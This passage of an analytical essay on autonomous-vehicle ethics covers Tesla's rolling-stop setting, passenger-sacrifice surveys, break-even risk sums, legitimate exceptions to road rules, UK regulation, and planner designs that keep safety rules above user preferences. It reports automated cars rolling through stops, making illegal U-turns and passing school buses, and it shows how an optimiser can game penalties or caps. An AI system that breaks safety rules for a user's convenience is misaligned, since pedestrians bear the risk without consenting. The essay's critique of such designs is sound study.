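Harsanyi used promises to explain why this kind of reliance calls for a rule. An act utilitarian asks of each promise whether breaking it would do more good than keeping it. One broken promise barely reduces people's trust, so she will often conclude that a small gain justifies breaking it. A rule utilitarian asks which rule about promises would do the most good if everyone knew it. If everyone knew that promises could be broken whenever that did slightly more good, people would stop relying on them, and much of their value would disappear. The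 rule can have exceptions, but only those that would do more good than harm if everyone knew about them.

Under both act and rule consequentialism, only results matter, but the two can lead to opposite answers for one driver at one junction. Rolling through a stop sign once at an empty junction saves a few seconds and doesn't change public trust in stop signs, so an act consequentialist may well do it. A rule consequentialist has to consider the results of a publicly known rule that lets all drivers roll through whenever they think it safe, including drivers who are in a hurry or judge distances badly.

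The disagreement almost disappears for the designer of a fleet, because she chooses once for every junction that any of the cars will reach. The strikes and the loss of trust are then all ordinary consequences of her one choice. Alger and Weibull (2016) found that, in simple models of how human motives could have evolved, natural selection favours a mixture of self-interest and morality. The moral part judges an act by what would happen if others did the same. An individual driver has to imagine that outcome, which a designer causes by releasing the policy to a million cars.

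Those million cars will also make the same mistakes as one another. Human drivers misjudge junctions in different ways, and some become more careful after a near miss. If one version of the software fails to recognise a child in a wheelchair, every car running it has that fault. A single update can correct the whole fleet, as Tesla's did in 2022, but the company has to discover the fault first, and it may do so only after someone is hurt.

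The full stop may not be the best possible rule. At open junctions with little traffic, a rule that let every car slow down and give way might do more good, and a rule consequentialist would then support it. But everyone would have to know about the rule, and an owner's private setting doesn't meet that condition because a pedestrian can't see which profile an approaching car is using.

### Safe cars for other people

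Owners may want exceptions for themselves that they would not grant to others. In six online surveys of US residents in 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found this pattern in a far more extreme case, whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its own passenger to save pedestrians (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2016).

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. Among the 451 people in the second survey, average approval was only 23 percent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

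People were much less keen to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50 on a 100-point scale. It fell to 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to reduce the number of deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for a car they would buy themselves.

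Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each buyer is tempted to choose the self-protective car, although people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if nobody did. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but the participants disliked that idea. In the fifth survey (376 people), support for legal enforcement was highest when an algorithm saved ten lives, and even then the 95 percent confidence interval for average agreement ran from 33 to 46 out of 100. In the last survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a rule that makes each car safer for others could increase deaths overall if it delays the spread of cars that crash less than human drivers do.

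These figures are weak evidence of what people would buy. Participants were answering questions about cars that nobody could yet buy, in stories where every outcome was certain. A question about dying beside one's own child probably also provokes a stronger reaction than a line in a car manual would. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the participants may not represent the US population and that early attitudes toward a new public issue may not last.

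The rolling stop has the same structure with far smaller stakes. Each owner saves a few seconds by rolling, but would probably want other people's cars to stop where her own children cross. A full stop takes only those few seconds, so the steep fall in willingness to buy is weak evidence of how a stop-sign rule would affect sales. One question in the paper applies directly to driving profiles. If a manufacturer offers several versions of its algorithm and a buyer knowingly chooses one, is she to blame for the harm that follows? A driver who picked Tesla's Average profile for its following distance would have a fair defence, much stronger than that of a driver who switched on a setting labelled "rolling stops".

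### A break-even calculation

How safe would a rolling stop have to be to pay for itself? The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that a roll saves three seconds and that the driver's time is worth 20 dollars an hour. The saving is then worth 20 × 3/3,600 dollars, or about 1.7 cents. Suppose also that a low-speed strike on a pedestrian costs 50,000 dollars on average, counting treatment, lost work and pain. If *p* is the probability that a roll causes a strike that a full stop would have prevented, rolling pays only if

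*p* × 50,000 < 0.0167, which means *p* < 1 in 3 million.

In general, the break-even probability is the value of the time saved divided by the cost of a strike. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different thresholds:

| Assumption changed | Value of time saved | Average cost of a strike | Rolling pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 cents | $50,000 | 1 strike in 3 million stops |
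| A roll saves only 1.25 seconds | 0.7 cents | $50,000 | 1 in 7.2 million |
| Time is worth $40 an hour | 3.3 cents | $50,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Strikes are mostly minor | 1.7 cents | $10,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| One strike in 100 is fatal, at $10 million per death | 1.7 cents | about $150,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| Strikes are mostly severe | 1.7 cents | $1 million | 1 in 60 million |

The answer is most sensitive to the average harm from a strike, which a designer is likely to know less well than any other input. Even if most strikes cause only bruises, a few deaths raise that average steeply.

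Whether a real car could meet the threshold depends on how often its software fails to notice people or predict their movements. Suppose that at one stop in 100 someone is about to step into the car's path, that the software misses this once in 10,000 times, and that a full stop would prevent half of the resulting strikes. Rolling then adds a risk of 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2 million, per stop, which is too high on the original assumptions. If the software failed only once in 100,000 times, the added risk would be 1 in 20 million. Rolling would then be the better choice on the original assumptions, but not if strikes were mostly severe. The decision therefore depends on the rate of a very rare error, which the designer would have to know quite precisely.

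Showing that the rate of strikes is low enough takes many rolls through stop signs. If a fleet rolled through 9 million stop signs without hitting anyone, we could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 3 million. For the 53,822 recalled Teslas, that would be about 170 rolls per car, which is not an unrealistic number. Tesla knew of no collisions, but its recall report to NHTSA does not include how many times the cars rolled, so nobody can compare the record with the threshold.

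The sum also leaves out who gains and who gets hurt. Imagine a million cars that each roll through four stop signs a day, adding a 1 in 3 million risk of hitting someone each time. In a year, each owner saves 73 minutes, worth about 24 dollars, and the cars hit about 490 extra people. The gains and losses are equal in dollars, but the people hit didn't choose the setting and don't benefit from the owners' saved time. Anyone who accepts Mill's condition, or thinks that pedestrians should have a veto, will want the risk to be far below break-even before a designer offers the setting.

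### The case for the rolling stop

Defenders of the rolling stop can say, with some justification, that the junction is empty, the car is moving slowly, most drivers do the same, and rolling saves time and energy. Tesla's seven conditions were meant to limit rolling to such junctions.

A full stop protects nobody if the junction really is empty, but the software can't distinguish an empty junction from one where it has missed someone. The car therefore can't pick out the rare occasions when the rule is most useful. Better perception makes those occasions rarer, which weakens this argument for following the rule.

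Low speed greatly reduces the danger to a person the car has detected. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts within half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 1.7 metres, so that person is in little danger. Low speed helps less when the car hasn't detected the person, because a car that has classified the way as clear will soon speed up. Starting from a full stop doesn't guarantee detection either, and the extra time may help little if the car's sensors already cover every direction at once.

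Common practice is weaker support than it seems. Mill took custom as presumptive evidence of what experience has taught people, but warned that their experience might be too narrow or that they might have misinterpreted it. Both warnings apply here. Someone who rolls through four stop signs a day for fifty years does it 73,000 times. If each roll added a 1-in-3-million risk of hitting someone, the habit would give her about a 2 percent chance of ever doing so, and she would almost certainly finish her driving life convinced that it was harmless. Mill also observed that customs suit customary circumstances. Human drivers developed this one while watching the road and making eye contact with each other, and a car that copies their speed may not make the same checks.

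The savings are real but small. Three seconds are worth about 1.7 cents on the assumptions above. An 1,800-kilogram car moving at 5.6 mph carries about 5,600 joules of kinetic energy, or 0.0016 kilowatt-hours. Even if an electric car lost all of that by stopping, replacing it at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 0.02 cents. A petrol car wastes more, but the cost is still a small fraction of the value of the time. Across a million cars, the time saved adds up to more than a million hours a year, and a designer should count both that time and the injuries across the same cars.

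Part of the case still holds despite these answers. Some stop signs probably stand where a give-way sign would do, and full stops there waste time for little or no benefit. A car might one day detect people so reliably that rolling through an open junction adds no measurable risk, and Raz's test would no longer favour the full stop on grounds of judgment alone. Both points support asking the road authority to change the sign, or the legislature to change the rule for cars that pass a public test. Pedestrians could then take part in the decision and would know what to expect. Neither point supports a setting that an owner switches on for herself while everyone else still expects cars to stop at the sign.

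## Deciding when the rule itself should give way

A driver who rolls through a stop sign saves time at other people's risk, but sometimes keeping a rule to the letter puts people in more danger than breaking it. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid centre line, a car that doesn't cross the line has to wait behind it in a live lane. When an ambulance comes up behind a car on a narrow street, the car may be able to make way only by mounting the pavement. On a motorway where nearly everyone is speeding, a car that keeps to the limit holds up the traffic behind it. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call such situations exceptional scenarios, in which safety is in tension with the road rules.

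### Danger avoided and time saved

A designer can separate these cases from ordinary hurry by comparing two quantities. Let *H*(keep) be the total harm that people on or near the road can expect from the safest lawful manoeuvre, and *H*(break) the harm they can expect if the car breaks the rule. A safety exception requires

*H*(break) < *H*(keep).

The time that the user saves appears on neither side.

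Suppose a car waiting behind the lorry has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit. Crossing the line carries only a 1 in a million chance of a head-on crash, but that crash would do perhaps twenty times as much harm, so crossing is twice as dangerous as waiting. If the oncoming lane is clearly visible, the chance of a head-on crash might fall to 1 in 10 million, which would make crossing five times safer than waiting.

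Someone could defend the rolling stop in the same way, because another driver may run into a car that stops. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought the way they stopped at junctions was a likely contributor. But a car can brake earlier and more smoothly and still stop, so the rolling stop has to be compared with a full stop done well.

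The law already contains some of these exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe, so the car behind the lorry would break no rule there. Mounting the kerb to let the ambulance pass is a harder case. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, but excuses a driver who did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle, and the Law Commission of England and Wales found very little case law on how far the excuse extends. A programmer would have to choose between relying on the excuse and following the Code's advice.

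### Who may grant an exception

In 2019 the European Commission appointed 14 independent experts to advise it on the ethics of automated driving. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), treats traffic rules as a means to road safety, not an end in themselves. It offers three ways to deal with a rule that works against safety:

- policymakers change the rule, so that the car can act safely without breaking it;
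- the car hands control to a human, who decides whether to break it;
- the car breaks the rule itself, provided that it can explain why, and the courts decide afterwards whether safety justified it.

The experts ruled out comfort and efficiency as justifications, which excludes the rolling stop. They also wanted a record of each case.

Handing control to a human only works if they have time to understand the situation. The experts cite a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve, drivers had two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. An ambulance usually gives more warning, but a driverless car may have nobody on board who can drive, in which case a remote operator would have to decide.

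Leaving the question to the courts is reasonable for one driver who makes one decision. It works less well for a fleet, because the same software may have broken the rule thousands of times before a judge sees a case.

Reed and two of his four co-authors had served on the European expert group, so their paper develops the group's recommendation rather than independently checking it. They looked at the 178 responses to a Law Commission consultation that asked when an automated car should be allowed to speed or mount the kerb. Some respondents thought it should never speed. Others would allow speeding to finish overtaking before meeting oncoming traffic, or while slowing gradually where the limit drops. Some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. None wanted cars to go well above the limit, and respondents did not support speeding merely because the user had asked for it.

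Most respondents would accept mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would also accept it, at low speed, to let an emergency vehicle through. Only about a third would accept it for the convenience of keeping traffic moving.

Reed and colleagues concluded that nobody could write a rule for every such situation. They proposed instead that each car use an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of which outcomes and actions count as good or bad, and choose the behaviour that scores highest. Elected legislators would set the function after public consultation and revise it as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still make one car feel sporty and another comfortable within the function's limits, but individual users could not change the function.

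That last condition separates the proposal from the "ethical knob" of Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), which would let an occupant choose among altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. Reed and colleagues object that an occupant who chooses the egoistic mode may cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

They are right about who should decide, but their method is harder to accept. In 2021 no such function existed, and legislators writing one would have to put numbers on trade-offs that traffic law mostly leaves vague. The car would also have to estimate the harms correctly and, like the robots that Milli and colleagues simulated, it will break the rule too often if its model omits a danger. A short list of permitted exceptions covers fewer situations, but pedestrians and regulators can read it.

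### The British standard

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart reviewed the law for four years and published their joint report in January 2022. They had proposed three possible safety standards for automated cars, which were to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers but disagreed about how much safer, so the Commissions recommended that the government publish a standard.

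The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The "careful and competent" standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also seems to allow exceptions to road rules, since a careful driver would go round a broken-down lorry.

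The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) don't explain what a self-driving vehicle should do when following traffic rules conflicts with minimising risk. Under Principle 1, vehicles should comply with traffic laws and the Highway Code, with no stated exception. Under Principle 6, they should seek to minimise risk to everyone on the road, and under Principle 8, they should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The minister only has to have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, so she could probably approve one that departs from Principle 1 for a good reason.

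Under Principle 10, a manufacturer that compares its car with human drivers should compare it with drivers who "follow traffic rules". It therefore could not justify rolling stops or speeding by showing that most people do the same.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a summary of its response, the trade association techUK supports the standard but asks the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility would help with the lorry, but it could also help a company that wanted its cars to drive faster, which is a reason to write the exceptions down.

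The public may want cars to follow the rules strictly but make exceptions to prevent injury. Reed's own consultancy led research on this, which is described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, the research's funder. Workshop participants strongly favoured cars that always obey the rules, but survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury wanted the car to minimise harm. These answers are compatible if the workshop participants were thinking of ordinary driving.

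The complete system is not yet in force. The consultation on the principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and Parliament still has to approve the final version. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

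### Is it safer to match faster traffic?

Some respondents to the Law Commission argued that an automated car should speed when the traffic around it does, because a slower car frustrates other drivers and tempts them into dangerous overtaking. Matching the speed of the next lane would also mean that no cars in that lane pass the automated car. If that lane holds 20 cars per mile travelling 10 mph faster than the automated car, 200 of them pass it every hour, and each pass is a chance for someone to misjudge a gap.

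The best-known evidence for this view is *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964), which compared the speeds of nearly 10,000 US drivers who had crashed with speeds measured on the same roads. Crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose as drivers went slower or faster. But the speeds of the crashed cars came from reports made after the crash, and many slow cars were slow because they were turning or stopping. *Accidents, Speed Deviation and Speed Limits* (West and Dunn, 1971) left turning vehicles out of a later set of crashes, and much of the extra risk for slow cars disappeared.

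Comparisons between whole roads can mislead in another way. Suppose that a driver's risk doubles with every extra 5 km/h and doesn't depend on anyone else's speed. If every car travels at 60 km/h, call the average risk 1. If half travel at 55 and half at 65, the average risk is (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25. The road with mixed speeds has 25 percent more crashes although the differences between cars cause none of them. Davis (2002) raised this problem in *Is the claim that "variance kills" an ecological fallacy?*

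The evidence on absolute speed is stronger. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) compared the reconstructed speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in Adelaide, Australia, with the speeds of 604 other cars at the same places and times of day. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit. The study found no speed below the limit with a risk significantly different from the risk at 60. People who speed may take other risks, which could exaggerate the effect of speed. The sample of 151 is also too small to rule out a modest danger in driving slowly.

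Studies of changed speed limits show the same pattern, and that objection applies less to them because the same roads carry much the same drivers before and after. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson summarised such changes in a rule of thumb that fatal crashes vary with about the fourth power of average speed. A 5 percent rise in average speed would therefore mean about 22 percent more fatal crashes, since 1.05⁴ is 1.22. Later researchers have found different exponents for different kinds of road, but it is well established that fatal crashes increase with speed. Physics explains much of this increase, since a car has a third more kinetic energy at 75 mph than at 65.

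So "matching traffic is safer" is a weak general reason to speed. It could be true for one car in dense, fast traffic, and a car crawling at 40 mph on a motorway shouldn't be considered safe. But a car at the limit can reduce the risk lawfully, for example by using the slow lane and leaving a long gap ahead. A large fleet also changes the traffic it joins, slowing some of the drivers behind it if it keeps to the limit and making speeding more normal if it matches speeders. Respondents to the Law Commission worried that any tolerance above the limit would become the real limit.

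Speeding to finish overtaking is a better candidate for an exception, because it lasts a few seconds and avoids a specific collision. Even so, some respondents said that a car that needs to speed should not have started to overtake. An owner's chosen margin above the speed limit lacks these justifications, because it has no time limit and isn't a response to a hazard.

### Changing the rule openly

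If a rule is wrong in a whole class of cases, legislators can change it. Idaho did this in 1982 by letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs. A cyclist there must slow down, give way to anyone with priority and stop if safety requires it, but may otherwise ride through. Delaware passed a similar law in 2017, and several other states have followed.

The crash figures are encouraging but limited. NHTSA's fact sheet *Bicyclist "Stop-As-Yield" Laws and Safety* reports that cyclists' injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5 percent in the year after the state passed its law, a figure from Meggs (2010), in *Bicycle Safety and Choice*. It also reports that crashes involving cyclists at stop-sign junctions in Delaware fell by 23 percent in the 30 months after its law, compared with the 30 months before.

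Neither comparison shows that the law caused the fall. The Idaho figure covers one year and includes injuries that had nothing to do with stop signs. There are no counts of how many people cycled, so injuries may have fallen only because fewer people did. Random variation alone could also plausibly explain a drop from, say, 100 such crashes in a state before a law to 77 after it. The figures do give some reassurance that the laws didn't cause a large rise in injuries.

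The exception for cyclists is little guide to how cars should be treated. At the same speed, an 1,800-kilogram car carries about 20 times the kinetic energy of a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 90 kilograms, and a cyclist who misjudges a junction mostly endangers herself. Everyone at the junction can also see that the approaching vehicle is a bicycle, but they cannot see a car's driving profile. The procedure, in which legislators debated the exception in public, does carry over to cars.

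### What driverless operators do

Companies have made some of these decisions themselves. In 2014 a Google engineer told Reuters that the company's self-driving cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the traffic around them was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. That project became Waymo, which now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

For years people complained that Waymo's cars were too timid, but more recently they have complained that the cars are too aggressive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) described cars that pulled away the moment a light turned green and made illegal U-turns. Police in San Bruno, California, had stopped one for such a turn that September but had no driver to ticket. Waymo said it wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", which it said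 was necessary to operate at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco.

This defence applies to only some of the behaviour. A car that hesitates at every gap blocks traffic and confuses the people behind it, so prompt starts and firmer merging, which are lawful, may well improve safety. An illegal U-turn only saves time, yet the word "assertive" covers both kinds of driving, as it did in Tesla's menu.

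Waymo can also point to its crash record. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But the data stop in January 2025, before most of the complaints about assertive driving, so they can't show whether the newer style is as safe. A good average also doesn't excuse a particular violation. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. No public evidence shows that assertive programming was the cause.

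Emergency vehicles have posed the opposite problem. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief said her department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. When Waymo's software has trouble interpreting a scene, it can send a remote worker a request for guidance. This resembles the European group's second route, although the software keeps control of the driving.

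The question has barely arisen in London. Operators have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver since May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that the permit scheme remained unused. The cars that Wayve runs with Uber hold private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

### A test for a legitimate exception

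A designer can allow a system to break a safety rule if the exception meets four conditions.

1. **It serves the rule's purpose.** The car breaks the rule because doing so leaves people safer than any lawful manoeuvre would. Saved time doesn't count.
2. **The designer wrote it down beforehand.** The text gives the situation, the highest speed and the longest duration, and the regulator has seen it. A company that explains a violation only afterwards can find a safety reason for almost anything.
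3. **The system records each use.** The record includes what the car detected and which lawful options it rejected, so that an investigator can check the first condition.
4. **It does not depend on the user's taste.** The car makes the same exception for a patient passenger and an impatient one, in every driving profile.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped lorry | Passes if the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre |
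| Mounting the kerb for an ambulance | Passes only at walking pace, on an empty pavement, where there is no other way to make room |
| Exceeding the limit briefly to finish overtaking | Passes if a hazard appeared after the car began to overtake |
| Matching faster traffic for a whole journey | Fails the first condition on present evidence |
| Tesla's rolling stop of 2022 | Fails the first and fourth, although Tesla had specified seven conditions for it |

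The hardest case for the test is a passenger who wants the car to go faster because she is having a heart attack. Her wish is more than a preference, and a human driver might reasonably run a red light for her at an empty junction. An "emergency" button would work poorly because people late for a train would press it too. The car could instead connect her to a remote operator, who can call an ambulance, direct the car to meet it and, if the designer has provided for this in advance, authorise a specific exception on the way.

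## Making the rule win when the system plans and trains

A designer may decide that her car will always stop fully at stop signs, but its software may also contain a learned score for what the user likes, which can conflict with that rule at every junction. She can combine the rule and the score in four main ways, some of which enforce the rule much more reliably than others when the user is impatient.

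A car approaches an empty junction, and its planner compares a smooth full stop with a roll at 5.6 mph. For each trajectory *x*, *s*(*x*) is the time in seconds it saves compared with the full stop, so *s*(*x*) is 3 for the roll and 0 for the stop. *V*(*x*) is 1 if the trajectory breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* measures the user's impatience in points per second saved.

### A penalty in a weighted sum

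The simplest method adds everything up. The planner picks the trajectory with the highest value of

*w*·*s*(*x*) − 10·*V*(*x*).

The full stop scores 0 and the roll scores 3*w* − 10, so the car rolls once *w* passes 10/3, or about 3.3 points per second. The 10 points subtracted for breaking the rule are a soft penalty, meaning a large enough benefit can outweigh them. The car stops for a user with a weight of 2 and rolls for a user with a weight of 5.

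A penalty of 100 would only move the threshold to 33. That might be enough if no user's weight got that high, but a weight learned with the Bradley-Terry model has no upper limit if the driver picks the rolling stop every time. The designer can cap the weight herself. If she limits *w* to 3, rolling gains at most 9 points here and a penalty of 10 is enough. But at a junction where rolling saves 4 seconds, it can gain 12, so she has to know the most time rolling could save at any sign the car will meet.

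An enormous penalty causes a different problem, because it can also outweigh the other safety terms in the sum. Suppose the car detects a stop sign late, with a lorry close behind. If the penalty is 1,000 points for rolling through the sign and 500 for a probable rear-end collision, the car brakes hard in front of the lorry.

Grading the penalty by speed leaves small violations with little penalty, even though it seems fairer. With gentle braking, about 1.25 of the three seconds saved come from not slowing to rest, and the other 1.75 from not standing at the line. A car that creeps across at 1 mph therefore still saves about two seconds. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to speed, from 10 at 5.6 mph to about 1.8 at 1 mph, creeping scores better than stopping whenever each second saved has a weight above 0.9.

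### A cap on the average

In the second method the designer limits how often the car may break the rule. The software looks for the way of driving that gives

the highest average of *w*·*s*(*x*), provided that the average of *V*(*x*) is at most *d*.

Suppose she sets *d* at 0.01, which allows one violation in 100 stops. A very impatient user, with a weight of 50, then gets no more rolling stops than anyone else. But nothing discourages the car from using its full allowance, so a patient user's car, with a weight of 2, now also rolls through one sign in 100, though it would never have rolled under the penalty of 10. If a million cars each meet four stop signs a day, they roll through 40,000 signs a day without exceeding the cap.

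The software will also use its permitted violations where they save the most time. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves 3 seconds at 99 signs and 8 seconds at the hundredth, where a car that stops has to wait for people crossing. If one violation is allowed, the software will roll through the sign where people are crossing, unless another rule forbids it. A 1 percent cap on the whole fleet's average has a similar flaw. If one owner in ten is impatient and the other owners' cars never roll, the impatient owners' cars can roll through 10 percent of their signs.

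Software usually enforces such a cap by adjusting a penalty until the average meets the cap. For a user with a weight of 5, the penalty has to rise above 15 to stop ordinary rolls. This works better than a fixed penalty because the penalty rises with the user's impatience.

A cap of zero would work in principle, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number is zero. This would make the cap a hard constraint, a limit that no benefit can outweigh. In practice, the designer estimates the average from a limited number of trials. If she sees no violations in 1,000 simulated stops, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence.

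### A strict ranking

The third method compares the rule first and looks at the user's taste only to break a tie. The planner ranks *x* above *y* if

*V*(*x*) < *V*(*y*), or *V*(*x*) = *V*(*y*) and *w*·*s*(*x*) > *w*·*s*(*y*).

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The full stop now ranks above the roll whether *w* is 5 or 5 million. The user's weight can still determine whether the full stop is gentle or brisk. Weighted temporal logic, the formal language that Karagulle and colleagues use, builds a similar priority into the learned score itself.

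The method works here because *V* is either 0 or 1, so ties are common. Many safety measures are continuous and almost never tie, so the passenger's preferences would almost never count. Suppose *V* is instead the lowest speed the car reaches, and sensor noise makes two full stops register as 0.001 and 0.002 metres per second. The ranking puts the first stop ahead, even if it takes five seconds longer and throws the passenger forward. A car that ranked the probability of a collision first in this way might never leave its parking space, since staying there is nearly always a little safer.

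The remedy is a threshold below which differences don't matter. The designer might define *V* as max(0, lowest speed − 0.05), in metres per second. Every trajectory that slows to 0.05 or less then scores exactly zero, and the user's preference decides among them. But an impatient user's car will tend to slow only to the threshold. Under the test described earlier, in which a car counts as stopped at 0.5 metres per second or less for half a second, it could travel 25 centimetres during its "stop". The threshold should therefore be about as large as the measurement error and no larger.

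### A final check

In the fourth method the planner may use any score it likes, but a separate program tests the result and rejects unlawful trajectories. The car takes

the trajectory with the highest *w*·*s*(*x*) among those with *V*(*x*) = 0.

In the example, this has the same effect as the strict ranking, because the program rejects the roll and the car stops. The program's practical advantage is that it works with a planner whose inner workings nobody understands, such as a large neural network. Engineers can also test a short program like this much more thoroughly than the planner.

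A final check that rejects unlawful trajectories needs a fallback for when no lawful one is left. On ice, a car may be unable to stop before the line whatever it does, and the fallback could be to brake as hard as the tyres allow. The check must also look far enough ahead. A gentle stop from 30 mph, braking at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 45 metres. If the planner's trajectories cover only two seconds, the check covers only 27 metres of road, and by the time it finds the violation the car has to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared.

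*Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes highway-driving software that applies the check before the car has a detailed trajectory. The software lists the manoeuvres open to the car and discards any that would leave too little distance to another vehicle. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of efficiency, the user's preferences and consistency with the previous choice. A user can express a dislike of overtaking on the right, for example, but no weight can restore a discarded manoeuvre.

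In simulated dense traffic, a trajectory planner with this layer completed all 64 one-minute runs. Without it, the same planner completed 87.5 percent of them, at almost the same average speed. But Xu and colleagues switched off the user's preferences for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the method stays safe when those preferences conflict with it. They tested preferences separately, with three volunteers. The safety check also assumed that surrounding cars would carry on as they were.

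| Method | Weight 2 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 | Icy road, no lawful trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, penalty of 10 | Stops | Rolls | Rolls | Crossing speed depends on the weight |
| Cap of 1 percent | Rolls at 1 sign in 100 | Rolls at 1 sign in 100 | Rolls at 1 sign in 100 | The crossing uses up part of the allowance |
| Strict ranking | Stops | Stops | Stops | Crosses as slowly as it can |
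| Final check | Stops | Stops | Stops | Needs a fallback |

The last column assumes that *V* measures how badly a trajectory breaks the rule. If *V* is only 0 or 1, every trajectory on the ice scores 1, so a strict ranking chooses among them by the user's preference, and the impatient user's car crosses the line as fast as it can.

### Rulebooks

A car has to obey many rules, some of which will conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) extended the strict ranking to handle these conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, which used the method in its cars.

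Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores an outcome zero if it complies and higher the worse the violation. Censi and colleagues advise designers to consider carefully what the car should do when it has to break a rule. If a car must exceed a 45 km/h speed limit, a yes-or-no rule gives it no reason to do so only briefly, so they suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

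The rulebook also sets priorities among the rules. An outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. Suppose a designer ranks avoiding collisions first, the stop sign second and the user's time last. The car may then roll through a stop sign to avoid a collision, but never to save time. At an empty junction, rolling through breaks the stop-sign rule and does no better on collisions, so a full stop is better. If a lorry behind were about to hit the stopping car, rolling through would be better because it would do better on collisions.

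Designers can leave two rules unranked and decide their order later. They can also give two rules equal rank and merge them into one, for instance by adding them with weights. The weights again set an exchange rate between the rules, so saving the user time must never have the same rank as obeying the stop sign. Adding a new rule is sure to leave the existing order intact only if it goes at the bottom, so the bottom is a natural place for a user's tastes.

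Censi and colleagues use a threshold of the kind described above. For passing a parked car, their clearance rule scores

max(0, *C*₀ − *l*),

where *l* is the sideways distance to the parked car and *C*₀ is the distance the designer considers sufficient. Beyond *C*₀, all trajectories tie and lower rules decide. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and squeezed past.

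They suggest learning *C*₀ from data so that the car can adapt to local habits, and argue that this can never compromise safety because the safety rules rank higher. But this is true only of the dangers those rules cover. If the only higher rule forbids collisions, and the car learns *C*₀ for cyclists from drivers who pass them closely, it will pass closely too, without breaking a safety rule unless it hits someone.

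A planner also applies a bad ranking as strictly as a good one. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking avoided blame but led to a faster impact, and the people in the other vehicle might reasonably have chosen differently.

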